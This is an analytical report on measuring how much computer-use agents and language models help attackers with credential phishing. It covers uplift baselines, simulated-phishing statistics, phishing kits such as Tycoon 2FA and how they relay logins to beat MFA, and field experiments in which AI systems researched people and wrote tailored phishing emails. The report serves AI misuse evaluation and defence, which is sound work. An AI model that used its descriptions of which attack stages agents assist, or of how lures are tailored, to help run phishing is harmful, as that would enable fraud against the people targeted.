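# Measuring how much computer-use agents help attackers with phishing and credential theft

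## Computer-use agents, credential phishing and the meaning of uplift

A computer-use agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that operates a browser or desktop as a person would. It reads the contents of a screen or web page, then clicks, types and navigates through as many steps as the task needs. People use these agents for office work such as filling in forms and moving records between programs. Criminals also do routine work on computers, and much of it is for phishing.

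*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) follows Hadnagy and Fincher in defining phishing as sending emails that seem to come from reputable sources in order to influence people or obtain personal information. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors it to the recipient. In credential phishing, the attacker wants a username and password, and successfully logging in to the victim's account is called an account takeover. The FBI's complaint centre received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, more than about any other type of crime.

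Attackers could already phish and steal credentials without AI, using phishing kits (ready-made packages for running fake login pages), bulk mailers and scripts that try out stolen passwords. An agent makes the threat worse only if attacks succeed more often or cost less with it than without it. Evaluators call this change uplift. Their estimates of it depend heavily on which part of the attack they count and what they compare the agent with.

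### Agents, chatbots and scripts

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule for choosing the next action. The user supplies a goal g and constraints c. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot or the underlying text of a web page, adds it to an internal record hₜ of the task so far, and takes an action aₜ. The software responds, and the loop repeats with a new observation. Observations are always partial, windows change on their own, and a permission prompt may appear halfway through a plan.

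A chatbot that only writes text has no such loop with the software. A person has to decide what to do with its answer and then do it. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, attributes the difference to agents' tool use, planning that carries over from step to step, and actions that change systems or data. Chen and colleagues point out that a chatbot's mistake often remains text, while the same mistake by an agent can delete a file or leak a secret.

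A fixed script also acts without a person at the keyboard, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. It usually fails if a button has moved or a page includes a question the programmer did not foresee. An agent chooses each step based on what is currently on the screen, so it can handle some variation. The script is normally the better tool when nothing varies, because it is faster and cheaper to run. Any advantage of an agent over existing automation should therefore appear in tasks that differ from one target or website to the next.

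The boundaries of the term "computer-use agent" are less clear in practice. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it both to agents that work from screenshots with a mouse and to agents that type commands into a terminal. One command can replace a dozen clicks, so a result for one interface may not apply to the other. Screen-based agents are more relevant to credential phishing because webmail and login pages are designed for people using a browser.

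Attackers can also automate a browser without a computer-use agent, by using a script that a chatbot helped write. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, lists the misuses of AI that Google's threat analysts had observed. One is automating workflows with Selenium, a common tool for scripting a browser, for example to log into a compromised account.

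### The stages of credential phishing

Security researchers usually break an attack into stages. Rodriguez and colleagues use the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives", and they include phishing among seven representative types of attack. The chain suits intrusions that install malicious software. Credential phishing can skip installation because the attacker logs in with the victim's password, so a sequence built around the victim's actions describes it better.

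| Stage | What happens | Where a text model could help | Where help requires operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The attacker decides whom to approach | Sorting a list that the attacker supplies | Looking for candidates on live websites |
| Research | The attacker gathers facts about the target | Summarising material that the attacker pastes in | Moving through sites and collecting the material |
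| Message | The attacker writes the lure | Drafting, translating, tailoring | Nowhere |
| Delivery | The message reaches the inbox | Little beyond the wording | Running the accounts that send it |
| Click | The recipient follows the link | Indirectly, through the message | Indirectly, through better research |
| Credential entry | The recipient fills in the false login page | Producing the page's text and code | Putting the page online and maintaining it |
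| Login past further checks | The attacker signs in and meets, for example, a request for a one-time code | Advice, or a script | Working through login pages that differ between services |
| Gain | The attacker obtains money, data or further access | Summarising documents, drafting follow-up messages | Finding a way around an unfamiliar account |

The victim performs two of these stages, the click and the credential entry, so AI can affect them only through something the attacker prepared earlier. A text model can help with a fair amount of the rest, including the false page as well as the message. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Begou and colleagues used a language model to clone websites for phishing.

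The last column should be read with existing tools in mind. Although an agent is the only *AI* help available at those points, bulk mailers already send messages, phishing kits already host pages and store what victims type, and login scripts already test passwords. That leaves agents the work that is too varied for a script and too tedious or voluminous for an attacker to want to do by hand. Such work plausibly includes researching individual targets and, after a victim has entered a password, dealing with the checks and menus of a particular service. Koch counts credential abuse among the phases that agents make cheaper, but his paper synthesises public reports and does not measure how much cheaper.

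### Uplift as a counterfactual comparison

Uplift is the change in an attacker's results caused by having the AI system. In the notation of causal inference, each attacker has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it, and uplift is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one attacker attempting one attack, so researchers usually run a randomized controlled trial. They give the system to randomly chosen participants and use the other participants' results in place of the missing outcome. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such trials, and defines the trials as measuring uplift relative to a control group.

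They also call the name a misnomer, because uplift can be zero or negative, and some trials find that AI does not improve performance. Others use the term loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift to real-world harm by bad actors, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means a change in performance from one model version to the next. OpenAI's usage compares two models and leaves out the person. The same paper offers a useful test for any claim of uplift, which is whether its author can name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the change, the period, and the comparison.

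The baseline is what the attacker would achieve without the AI system, using the tools already available. A study's control group is meant to reproduce that baseline, but may not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that researchers often allow the control group basic internet access, but that simulating an appropriate risk baseline may still not be straightforward. In a phishing study, volunteers who have a web browser but no phishing kit or bulk mailer are worse equipped than an ordinary criminal, so the measured uplift will include help that criminals already get from existing tools. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they must use students or professionals, whose motives and experience differ.

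Researchers express uplift in three common forms, two of which are the difference p₁ − p₀ and the ratio p₁/p₀, where p₀ is the success rate without the system and p₁ is the rate with it. The difference and the ratio can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose, as an invented example, that novice attackers improve from 1% to 3% and a practised gang improves from 20% to 25%. The novices' rate triples while the gang's rises by only a quarter, but the gang gains 50 extra successes per 1,000 targets and the novices gain 20. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states and other well-resourced groups. Their relative uplift may be small because they start high, but a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group.

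Published results mix these forms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that lists ratios of 2.53 and 4.16 alongside studies that tested differences in average scores. Readers cannot put these results on one scale without the underlying rates.

The third form is the change in cost per success, which is the attacker's total spending on labour, computing and infrastructure divided by the number of successes, with and without the system. The evaluator has to define success, because a click costs far less than an account takeover. An attacker who reaches ten times as many people for the same money, with the same share falling for the attack, has ten times the victims but an unchanged success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish this kind of "throughput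 uplift", which increases scale and speed, from "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks. They argue that falling cost is the primary cyber risk from advanced AI, and they propose measuring an AI system's completion time against that of a human or a non-AI tool, along with its reliability, the expertise it requires and how well it repeats a task across many targets.

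### Four comparisons

A finding that "AI" raised an attacker's success rate leaves open which AI, and who was doing what. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart:

- a person with existing tools, which is the baseline;
- a person with those tools and a chatbot;
- a person with those tools and a computer-use agent;
- an agent working alone.

Comparing the chatbot with the baseline measures the value of generated text and advice. A claim about computer-use agents has to rest on the comparison between the agent and the chatbot, which measures what computer use itself adds. The chatbot and the agent should run on the same underlying model, because otherwise the result mixes the value of operating software with the value of a newer or larger model. The person with the chatbot also needs to keep the mailers, kits and scripts, including any script the chatbot helped to write.

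Many study designs have no chatbot group. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an uplift study outside security, on reproducing the results of scientific papers. One group could use documentation and web forums but no generative AI, and the other had a coding agent. This is a sensible way to learn whether the agent is useful, but it cannot show how much of the agent's uplift a chatbot would also have provided. The omission could matter a great deal for phishing, where so much of the work is writing, which a chatbot can do.

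Testing the agent alone also shows how much human labour it could save an attacker. An agent working alone may do worse than a person assisted by one and still appeal to a criminal, because nobody has to supervise it. The assisted arrangement is human-in-the-loop if a person checks or corrects the agent's work before using it, and the hours spent checking should be counted as labour.

The baseline also changes over time. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that AI tools are now so embedded in everyday work that a realistic control condition is hard to specify. Many attackers presumably have a chatbot already, so a person with a chatbot may be the more realistic baseline for deciding whether to release a new agent. A person without AI is still the right baseline for measuring how AI has affected phishing overall.

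### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Of every 1,000 targets, 90% receive the message, 10% of those recipients click, half of those who click enter their credentials, and the attacker manages to log in with 40% of the credentials. The rates multiply: 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.018, or 1.8% of targets. (The submission rate is the share of *recipients* who enter credentials, so here it is 5%; the factor of 0.5 applies only to those who clicked.)

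| Invented case | Delivered | Clicked | Entered credentials | Accounts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 900 | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Click rate doubled | 900 | 180 | 90 | 36 |
| Login rate doubled | 900 | 90 | 45 | 36 |
| Both doubled | 900 | 180 | 90 | 72 |

Doubling either the click rate or the login rate would give the attacker 36 accounts instead of 18, but researchers who count only clicks would miss the increase in logins. This matters for computer-use agents because a better message affects the click rate, where a chatbot can already help, while the ability to operate software may mainly affect the login rate. The illustrative phishing model in Jackson and colleagues' paper ends even earlier, at whether an employee opens the malicious email, so nothing an agent did with a stolen password could change its result.

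Suppose now that a chatbot doubles the click rate, and that an agent does the same and also doubles the login rate. The chatbot user takes over the accounts of 3.6% of targets and the agent user 7.2%. A study with only the baseline and agent groups would report a fourfold increase, although computer use accounted for only a doubling. The agent's added gain is 3.6 percentage points and the chatbot's is 1.8, but the agent's is larger only because it came second and had more captured credentials to work on.

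The cost per takeover can change even if every rate stays the same. If the original campaign cost $900, each of its 18 takeovers cost $50. Doubling either rate at the same spending would reduce that to $25. An agent that halved the spending and still produced 18 takeovers would also reduce it to $25, but the difference in success rates would be zero and their ratio would be one.

The stages of a real attack are less independent than multiplying their rates implies. A more persuasive message may draw in hesitant people who click but stop at the login page. If the click rate doubled to 20% but only a quarter of those who clicked entered their credentials, the attacker would still end up with 18 accounts.

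## What attackers achieve without AI

The largest body of evidence on how often people fall for phishing comes from simulated campaigns, in which an employer sends its staff harmless imitations and records who responds. Click rates in these campaigns run from under 2% to over 30%, so there is no single human baseline. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) found that whole range at one employer, UC San Diego Health, which sent ten different lures to 19,789 staff over eight months of campaigns in 2023. An AI-written lure that drew clicks from 10% of those staff would have been about five times as effective as the weakest of the ten and about a third as effective as the strongest.

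A baseline figure depends on the message, the recipients, the defences around them and which action the researchers counted. The action matters because far more people click a link than go on to type in a password.

### Simulated phishing at scale

*A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, published by Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations, is one of the largest recent analyses and draws on 2.47 million simulated attacks. Townsend (2026) covered it in September in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*. The simulations went to 1,288 organisations, but the findings rest on the 648 that had a complete 12-month record, with 123,692 users in total. These were small and mid-sized businesses, whereas most published figures describe large enterprises with their own security teams.

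Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) found that 1.57% of users entered their credentials in their first phishing simulation, before any training had taken effect, and that more people reported that message than clicked on it. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) gives much higher figures from the same data because it counts people instead of messages. Among construction staff, 41.31% clicked and 16.47% entered their credentials at least once during the year.

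Pistachio argues that credential entry and reporting are more informative than clicks. Someone who clicks may still recognise the fake page and stop, and someone who reports the message lets the security team remove it from other inboxes. Clicks can also fall just because staff have learned to spot a familiar template. Between the six-month and twelve-month stages of the training programmes, clicks fell by 27% and credential entries by 41%, so credential entries per click fell by about a fifth.

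The evidence on reporting is less favourable than the company suggests. At the twelve-month stage, users reported messages 1.8 times as often as they clicked. That ratio had risen since the six-month stage only because clicks fell faster than reports, which fell by 19%. Help Net Security notes that each stage covered a somewhat different set of organisations and users. People also received fewer tests at the later stage (2.8 each, down from 3.5). These trends are therefore weak evidence that any individual became harder to fool.

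John Wilson, a threat researcher at the security company Fortra, prefers the click rate. In Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026), he argues that one click can be enough to infect an organisation with malware. That is a sensible measure for a company assessing its whole exposure, but an attacker who wants a password does not get it from a click alone. Clicks are also harder to count because mail scanners follow links automatically. Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks that came from Microsoft's own systems.

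Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* gives a click rate of 5.42% and a submission rate of 1.99%. The data cover 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). Academic studies are far smaller but describe their methods more fully. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested staff at a US financial technology firm. The rates below are shares of messages sent.

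| Study | Recipients | Clicked | Entered credentials | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Staff in many industries | 5.42% | 1.99% | 10.5% |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university employees | 12.47% | 2.99%, where measured | 5.62% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 financial technology employees | 10.4% | Not measured | 9.6% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital employees | 1.8% to 30.8%, by lure | Not measured | Not measured |

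Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives an even lower median click rate of 1.4% for email simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). A median doesn't rise when the most successful campaigns fool more people, so it can be well below an average over all messages.

### What moves the rate

The choice of message affects click rates most. At UC San Diego Health, 1.82% of recipients clicked on a notice about an Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked on one about vacation policy. Only 7.62% clicked on a message about enrolling for staff benefits, a similar theme to vacation policy.

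The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) devised the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing message is to recognise. Raters look for cues that could give the message away, such as spelling mistakes, suspicious links and inconsistent formatting. They also assess its premise alignment, or how well it fits the recipient's ordinary work. Messages with fewer cues and higher alignment are rated harder to recognise.

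Rozema and Davis had a firm's security staff rate 19 templates in this way, then sent one message to each of 12,511 employees. The click rate was 7.0% for messages rated easy to spot, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. Difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, because most people ignored even the hard messages, but an attacker would still have got about twice as many clicks with a hard message as with an easy one.

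The scale helps make comparisons fairer but cannot make two lures equivalent. Click rates differ twofold across its three levels, but seventeenfold among the ten hospital lures. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful for AI-generated phishing, which lacks many of the errors that raters look for. Researchers who compare a polished AI message with a clumsy human one may be measuring the effect of correct spelling, which a careful attacker could achieve without AI.

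Phishing training has a much smaller effect in controlled studies than training companies claim. KnowBe4, which sells training, classes about a third of employees as likely to fall for phishing before training and 19% after three months, according to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*. These figures have no untrained comparison group, so the fall could come from easier test messages. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned staff to four kinds of training or to none, and trained staff clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Rozema and Davis found no significant difference, with click rates of 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among untrained staff, but their untrained group of 462 people was too small to detect an effect of 1.7 points.

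Warning employees may work about as well as training them. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did no better than employees who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Employees also warn each other. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long workplace study, divided its participants into 30 groups partly to stop people in the same department from alerting each other to the test. Real attackers don't have that protection. In Rozema and Davis's study, 17 templates drew both clicks and reports. For about half of them, the first report came before the first click, and a real security team could have used that report to delete the remaining copies.

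Click rates also vary by occupation. With a nearly identical mix of easy and hard tests, the share of Pistachio's users who clicked at least once in the year ranged from 26.35% in design departments to 41.31% in construction. IT staff were near the lower end at 28.53%, so technical knowledge offered limited protection. In the Fortra data, defence employees clicked on 13.02% of simulated links, more than twice the overall rate, although they reported nearly a quarter of the messages.

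These differences between people persist. Hydari and colleagues found that 20.04% of employees who had clicked on one simulation also clicked on the next, compared with 9.25% of those who had not. Most of that gap reflected stable differences between employees rather than an effect of the earlier click or the training page that followed it. A researcher who tests an AI lure on people who have clicked before, and a human lure on everyone, would therefore find uplift caused by the choice of recipients.

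Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once after eight months. An attacker who needs only one account in an organisation can keep trying. An agent that sends five messages to each target should therefore be compared with a baseline that also allows five.

Most simulations leave out mail filters. Employers usually set the mail system to let the test messages through, because they want to measure their staff. In two separate months at UC San Diego Health, that setting failed for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the messages. Ho and colleagues excluded those groups from their results. Real phishing may get through more often, since a filter may recognise a stock template more easily than a new attack. Still, a simulated click rate applies only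 to messages that arrive. If filters stop 90% of an attacker's emails, a 10% click rate among the rest amounts to 1% of the emails sent.

### From click to loss

Researchers know most about the step from clicking to entering credentials. The submission and click rates in the Fortra data imply about 37 submissions for every 100 clicks. NCC Group, a security company that runs simulated campaigns, captured credentials about half as often as it recorded clicks, and about a third as often in the health and food sectors. The same ratio would be misleading for Hydari and colleagues' university, because only some of its campaigns measured credential entry.

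Phishing simulations normally end when someone submits a password. Researchers running a harmless campaign have no reason to test whether the password works, so the results cannot show how many submissions would have led to account takeovers. Some people type an old or incorrect password, and some accounts have further protection. Criminals can see more easily than researchers what happens after a password is submitted. The control panel of Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit that criminals rent, separates valid from invalid sign-in attempts, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026).

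The main further protection is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires another proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code. Tycoon 2FA gets around many forms of MFA, including text-message codes and approval prompts on a phone. It relays the victim's login to the real service and captures the resulting session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. Microsoft recommends methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys.

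It is harder to establish how many takeovers MFA prevents. Proofpoint's *Disruption targets Tycoon 2FA, popular AiTM PhaaS* says that 67% of organisations in the security company's data had at least one successful account takeover in 2025, and that 59% of the accounts taken over had MFA enabled. Interpreting the second figure requires knowing what share of all accounts had MFA, which Proofpoint does not give. If that share was also 59%, accounts with MFA were taken over as often as those without. If it was 90%, accounts without MFA were taken over about six times as often. Even if the share were known, the comparison would not isolate the effect of MFA, because organisations that require it probably differ in their other defences.

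The last step, from takeover to loss, is the least well measured. An intruder may steal data, sell the access, send phishing emails from the account or find nothing worth taking. Victims often cannot reconstruct what happened. In a survey of security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, SpyCloud (2026) found that 58% of organisations struggled to identify which credentials or session tokens a phishing incident had exposed. Reported crime losses do not measure how often takeovers lead to loss, because they omit takeovers in which nobody lost money.

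An evaluator can support a baseline submission rate with data, but has to assume how often submissions lead to takeovers and takeovers lead to losses. Agents might help most at those two steps. No published simulation provides a baseline for takeovers, so an evaluator needs to measure one in the same trial before claiming that agents doubled the number of takeovers.

### Phishing kits and other existing automation

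Many criminals buy or rent the technical part of a phishing attack. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (2022), which analysed more than 2,000 kits, describes a small community of experts who write kits for a much larger number of less skilled customers. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, examined 1,300 kits collected from 2020 to 2023 and found that the main components were very similar or identical across kits.

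Access to Tycoon 2FA started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, though Microsoft notes that prices could vary. Customers got ready-made message templates, imitation login pages, hosting arrangements and a record of each victim's responses. The subscription did not include sending the emails. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), other criminal services handled bulk mailing and turning access into money, so an ordinary customer might combine several services.

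Bulk login scripts also need no language model. A phishing kit that captures a live session can make these scripts unnecessary, because the victim has already logged in.

By mid-2025, the phishing service Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Microsoft links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, so the emails blocked in that one month outnumbered all known victims by more than 300 to one. In Fortra's simulations, by contrast, one recipient in 50 entered a password. The victim count is surely incomplete, and Proofpoint cites Microsoft for a similar number of organisations, each of which might have lost several accounts. But the service was sending tens of millions of messages every month, so the true count would have to be enormously higher for its success rate to approach 2%.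 Bulk phishing evidently works at success rates far below those of workplace simulations, because each extra message costs so little.

The service has also been hard to shut down. Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized 330 of its domains in March 2026. Elastic, a software company that tracks such threats, says the operators adapted within weeks, and CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* also describes it as still operating. An evaluator should not assume that criminals go back to working by hand after a takedown.

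### Working by hand or with a kit

The choice between these two baselines can decide whether an agent appears useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person needs 40 hours to take over ten accounts by hand and 10 hours with an agent. With a kit, the person needs 8 hours, and adding the agent reduces that to 6. The agent saves 30 hours in the first comparison but only 2 in the second, because the kit already eliminates most of the same work. The kit alone saves 32 hours, which at $350 a month is about $11 per hour saved.

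When a test asks an agent to produce a login page, collect passwords or check which ones work, the agent may perform every step competently and still add little, because a cheap and reliable product already does the same.

Kits lower the value of an agent at some stages but not all. According to Proofpoint, Tycoon 2FA campaigns are typically opportunistic and aimed at a broad range of organisations, so an agent that researches individual targets could still help. After a login, a kit may make an agent more valuable. If a kit delivers access to 50 accounts and the attacker has time to search only ten, an agent could search the other 40. The same agent would be of little use to an attacker who had captured only five accounts by hand. In that case, a study without a kit would understate the uplift.

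Some attackers have no phishing kit. The operator of Tycoon 2FA refused to sell access to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from a trusted intermediary. A newcomer without criminal contacts may face the same obstacle, and an agent could replace the service they can't buy. Evaluators can test both situations in a closed environment by giving one control group ready-made pages and test accounts, and having another start with nothing. If the agent helps only the second group, it lets more people attempt phishing but helps established criminals little.

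## Field experiments: AI-written and human-written phishing sent to real people

Two experiments have sent individually tailored, AI-written phishing emails to real people and compared their click rates with those of human-written emails. At a German university, a human writer's emails were clicked at more than twice the rate of an AI system's. Among 101 volunteers from in and around universities, AI-written and human-written emails were clicked equally often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the human-written emails in the two studies were very different and the smaller study had too few people to detect even a large gap.

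Both experiments used language models to research recipients on the web and write messages, then counted clicks. Neither tested a computer-use agent operating accounts, so they measure only what AI adds to the research and writing, where a person with a chatbot could get much of the same help.

### A university-wide test with small models

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger experiment, which was part of the regular phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig. The researchers collected 7,741 staff email addresses, searched the web for each one, and found public information about 4,010 people. The other 3,731 could receive only generic messages, because the AI system had no information about them to use in a personalized email.

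For each person with a public profile, the system read the first five search results, condensed them into a short description, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented identities and wrote an email. Most of the emails were about university business, such as conference invitations, seminars and offers to collaborate. The system used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that could run on a single graphics card. Czybik and colleagues chose them partly for privacy and partly because a cautious criminal might avoid a commercial service that could detect the activity.

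A senior security researcher wrote the human spear phishing messages for 100 randomly chosen recipients, working from the same kind of information and the same list of senders. The researcher spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the message. Everyone in each of the two generic groups received the same message. One group got a human-written password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training, and the other got an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

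The headline click rates were 10.0% for AI spear phishing, 24.2% for human spear phishing, 3.7% for the AI-written generic message and 4.1% for the human-written one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their data support a smaller increase.

Part of the problem is that the percentages have different denominators. The 330 clicks on AI spear phishing are 10.0% of the 3,310 emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. Calculated the same way, the AI system's rate is 10.4%, so this correction slightly favours AI.

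The choice of recipients matters much more. Everyone who received spear phishing had a public profile, but about 85% of those who received generic phishing did not. When both groups got the same generic messages, 5.9% of recipients with profiles clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without. One possible reason is that addresses with no public trace include more mailboxes that nobody reads.

The experiment does contain a fair comparison. Before sending anything, the researchers randomly assigned 600 people with profiles to receive generic messages, 300 for each version. An appendix to the preprint by Czybik and colleagues reports this group's results separately. The table covers only people with public profiles, and its last column gives 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method), the ranges of underlying rates reasonably compatible with each count.

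| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Human spear phishing | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9–33.5% |
| AI generic phishing | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 4.4–10.5% |
| Human generic phishing | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 3.0–8.1% |

The appendix lists click rates of 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic groups. These are clicks divided by the 300 people assigned to each group, rather than by the number of emails delivered.

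Among comparable people, AI spear phishing drew about 1.8 times as many clicks per email as generic phishing (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). The ratio is 2.1 against the human-written generic message alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), and 1.5 against the AI-written one, where the evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). This is still a substantial gain for an attacker. AI spear phishing produced 330 clicks from the 3,177 people who received it, whereas the password notice, at its 4.9% rate, would have produced about 157.

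The paper's exact figure for the increase is 2.74, which also appears in the version published in the August 2026 proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium. It matches the click rate for *all* spear phishing, including the human-written emails, divided by the rate for all generic phishing. The human writer's success therefore helped raise a figure that the paper attributes to AI in its discussion of costs. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives the increase as "three times" in its opening line and as 2.4 times further down.

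Even the matched comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The spear phishing messages were mostly academic invitations, while the generic messages were a password notice and a survey. Click rates at UC San Diego Health varied seventeenfold between unpersonalised lures, so the topic alone could account for some of the difference. An unpersonalised conference invitation would have been a better control. The two AI conditions also used different models, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o wrote the generic message. If GPT-4o wrote better messages, the comparison understates the effect of personalisation.

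The comparison between human and AI spear phishing has fewer of these problems. The researchers drew both groups at random from people with profiles, and the senders and topics were similar. The human's click rate was 2.3 times the AI system's, with an interval of about 1.6 to 3.4. That interval accounts for the small number of recipients but not for one person having written all the human emails. A less skilled phisher might have done no better than the AI system. More advanced models could also exceed the human result, which came from seven minutes of one researcher's work, although Czybik and colleagues describe it as an upper bound for such models.

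More information about a recipient did not make the AI system more successful. Czybik and colleagues divided recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. In the group with the shortest profiles, 12.7% clicked on AI spear phishing and 5.5% on generic messages. In the group with the longest profiles, the rates were 6.3% and 5.5%, so tailoring the message added only 0.8 percentage points.

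Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models, which reused facts directly when they had only a few but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when they had more. The recipients may also have differed, since academics with long public profiles presumably get many genuine invitations and may be choosier about them. Either way, an agent that gathers more facts about a target may not raise the click rate unless it also chooses well among them.

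### A smaller test with stronger models

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the smaller experiment in February 2026 in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. The results first appeared in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

The researchers recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

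The control group received an adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group received an email that the researchers wrote following published advice on phishing and persuasion. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for each person and wrote an individual email using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same system wrote the fourth group's emails, but two of the researchers checked each one and corrected it where they thought it necessary. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

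| Group | Recipients | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human in the loop | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

AI emails clearly beat the control email. Their click rate was 42 percentage points higher, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 17 points. The evidence that AI matched human experts is much weaker. The observed rates are almost identical, but the data are compatible with AI trailing by up to about 26 points or leading by up to about 25. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, which is reasonable for comparing AI with spam but not for showing that two good methods are equal. Estimating the difference between two click rates near 54% to within 10 points would require about 190 people in each group.

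A formatting error makes the expert result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended far beyond the intended phrase and covered several lines of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (about 73%), compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended.

Heiding and colleagues report the error and say that its effect is not statistically significant, but they compare the 11 affected emails with all 24, including those 11. Comparing them with the other 13 gives a wider gap, which could still easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). If the error did attract clicks, the intended expert email was weaker than 54% suggests, and AI may have been ahead. With only 13 unaffected emails, the confidence interval for their 38% click rate runs from 18% to 64%, which is too wide to show whether AI was ahead.

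The experts also sent the whole group the same email, which offered a place on a cross-disciplinary research project and suited almost any student or researcher. The study therefore compared 26 individually tailored AI emails with one well-judged human template. That comparison is realistic for attackers who use templates, but it does not show how AI would perform against a person who researched every target.

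Human checking did not measurably change the number of clicks. Each AI group produced 14, and their click rates differ only because one group had one more member. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails they checked, but three-quarters of those edits were minor wording changes. They corrected the underlying research for only 8%.

Heiding and colleagues present their results as evidence of rapid improvement since an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants. In that experiment, emails from OpenAI's GPT had click rates of 30–44%, while emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion guidelines had rates of 69–79%. A year later, both rates were 54%. About half of the narrowing came from a fall in the human rate, which better AI would not explain. The control rate also fell, from 19–28% to 12%. Differences in volunteers and messages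 between the two experiments could explain much of the apparent trend.

The researchers' own assessment of the emails is better evidence of progress. They judged that 25% of the AI emails in the earlier study needed no changes, compared with 71% in the later one. However, they knew which emails were which and had no independent raters.

### Why one study found a human lead

The main difference between the experiments is that Czybik and colleagues' researcher wrote to each person individually, using the same information as the AI system, while Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote a single message for everybody. The experts were also at a disadvantage because the AI system they were compared with had much more information about each recipient.

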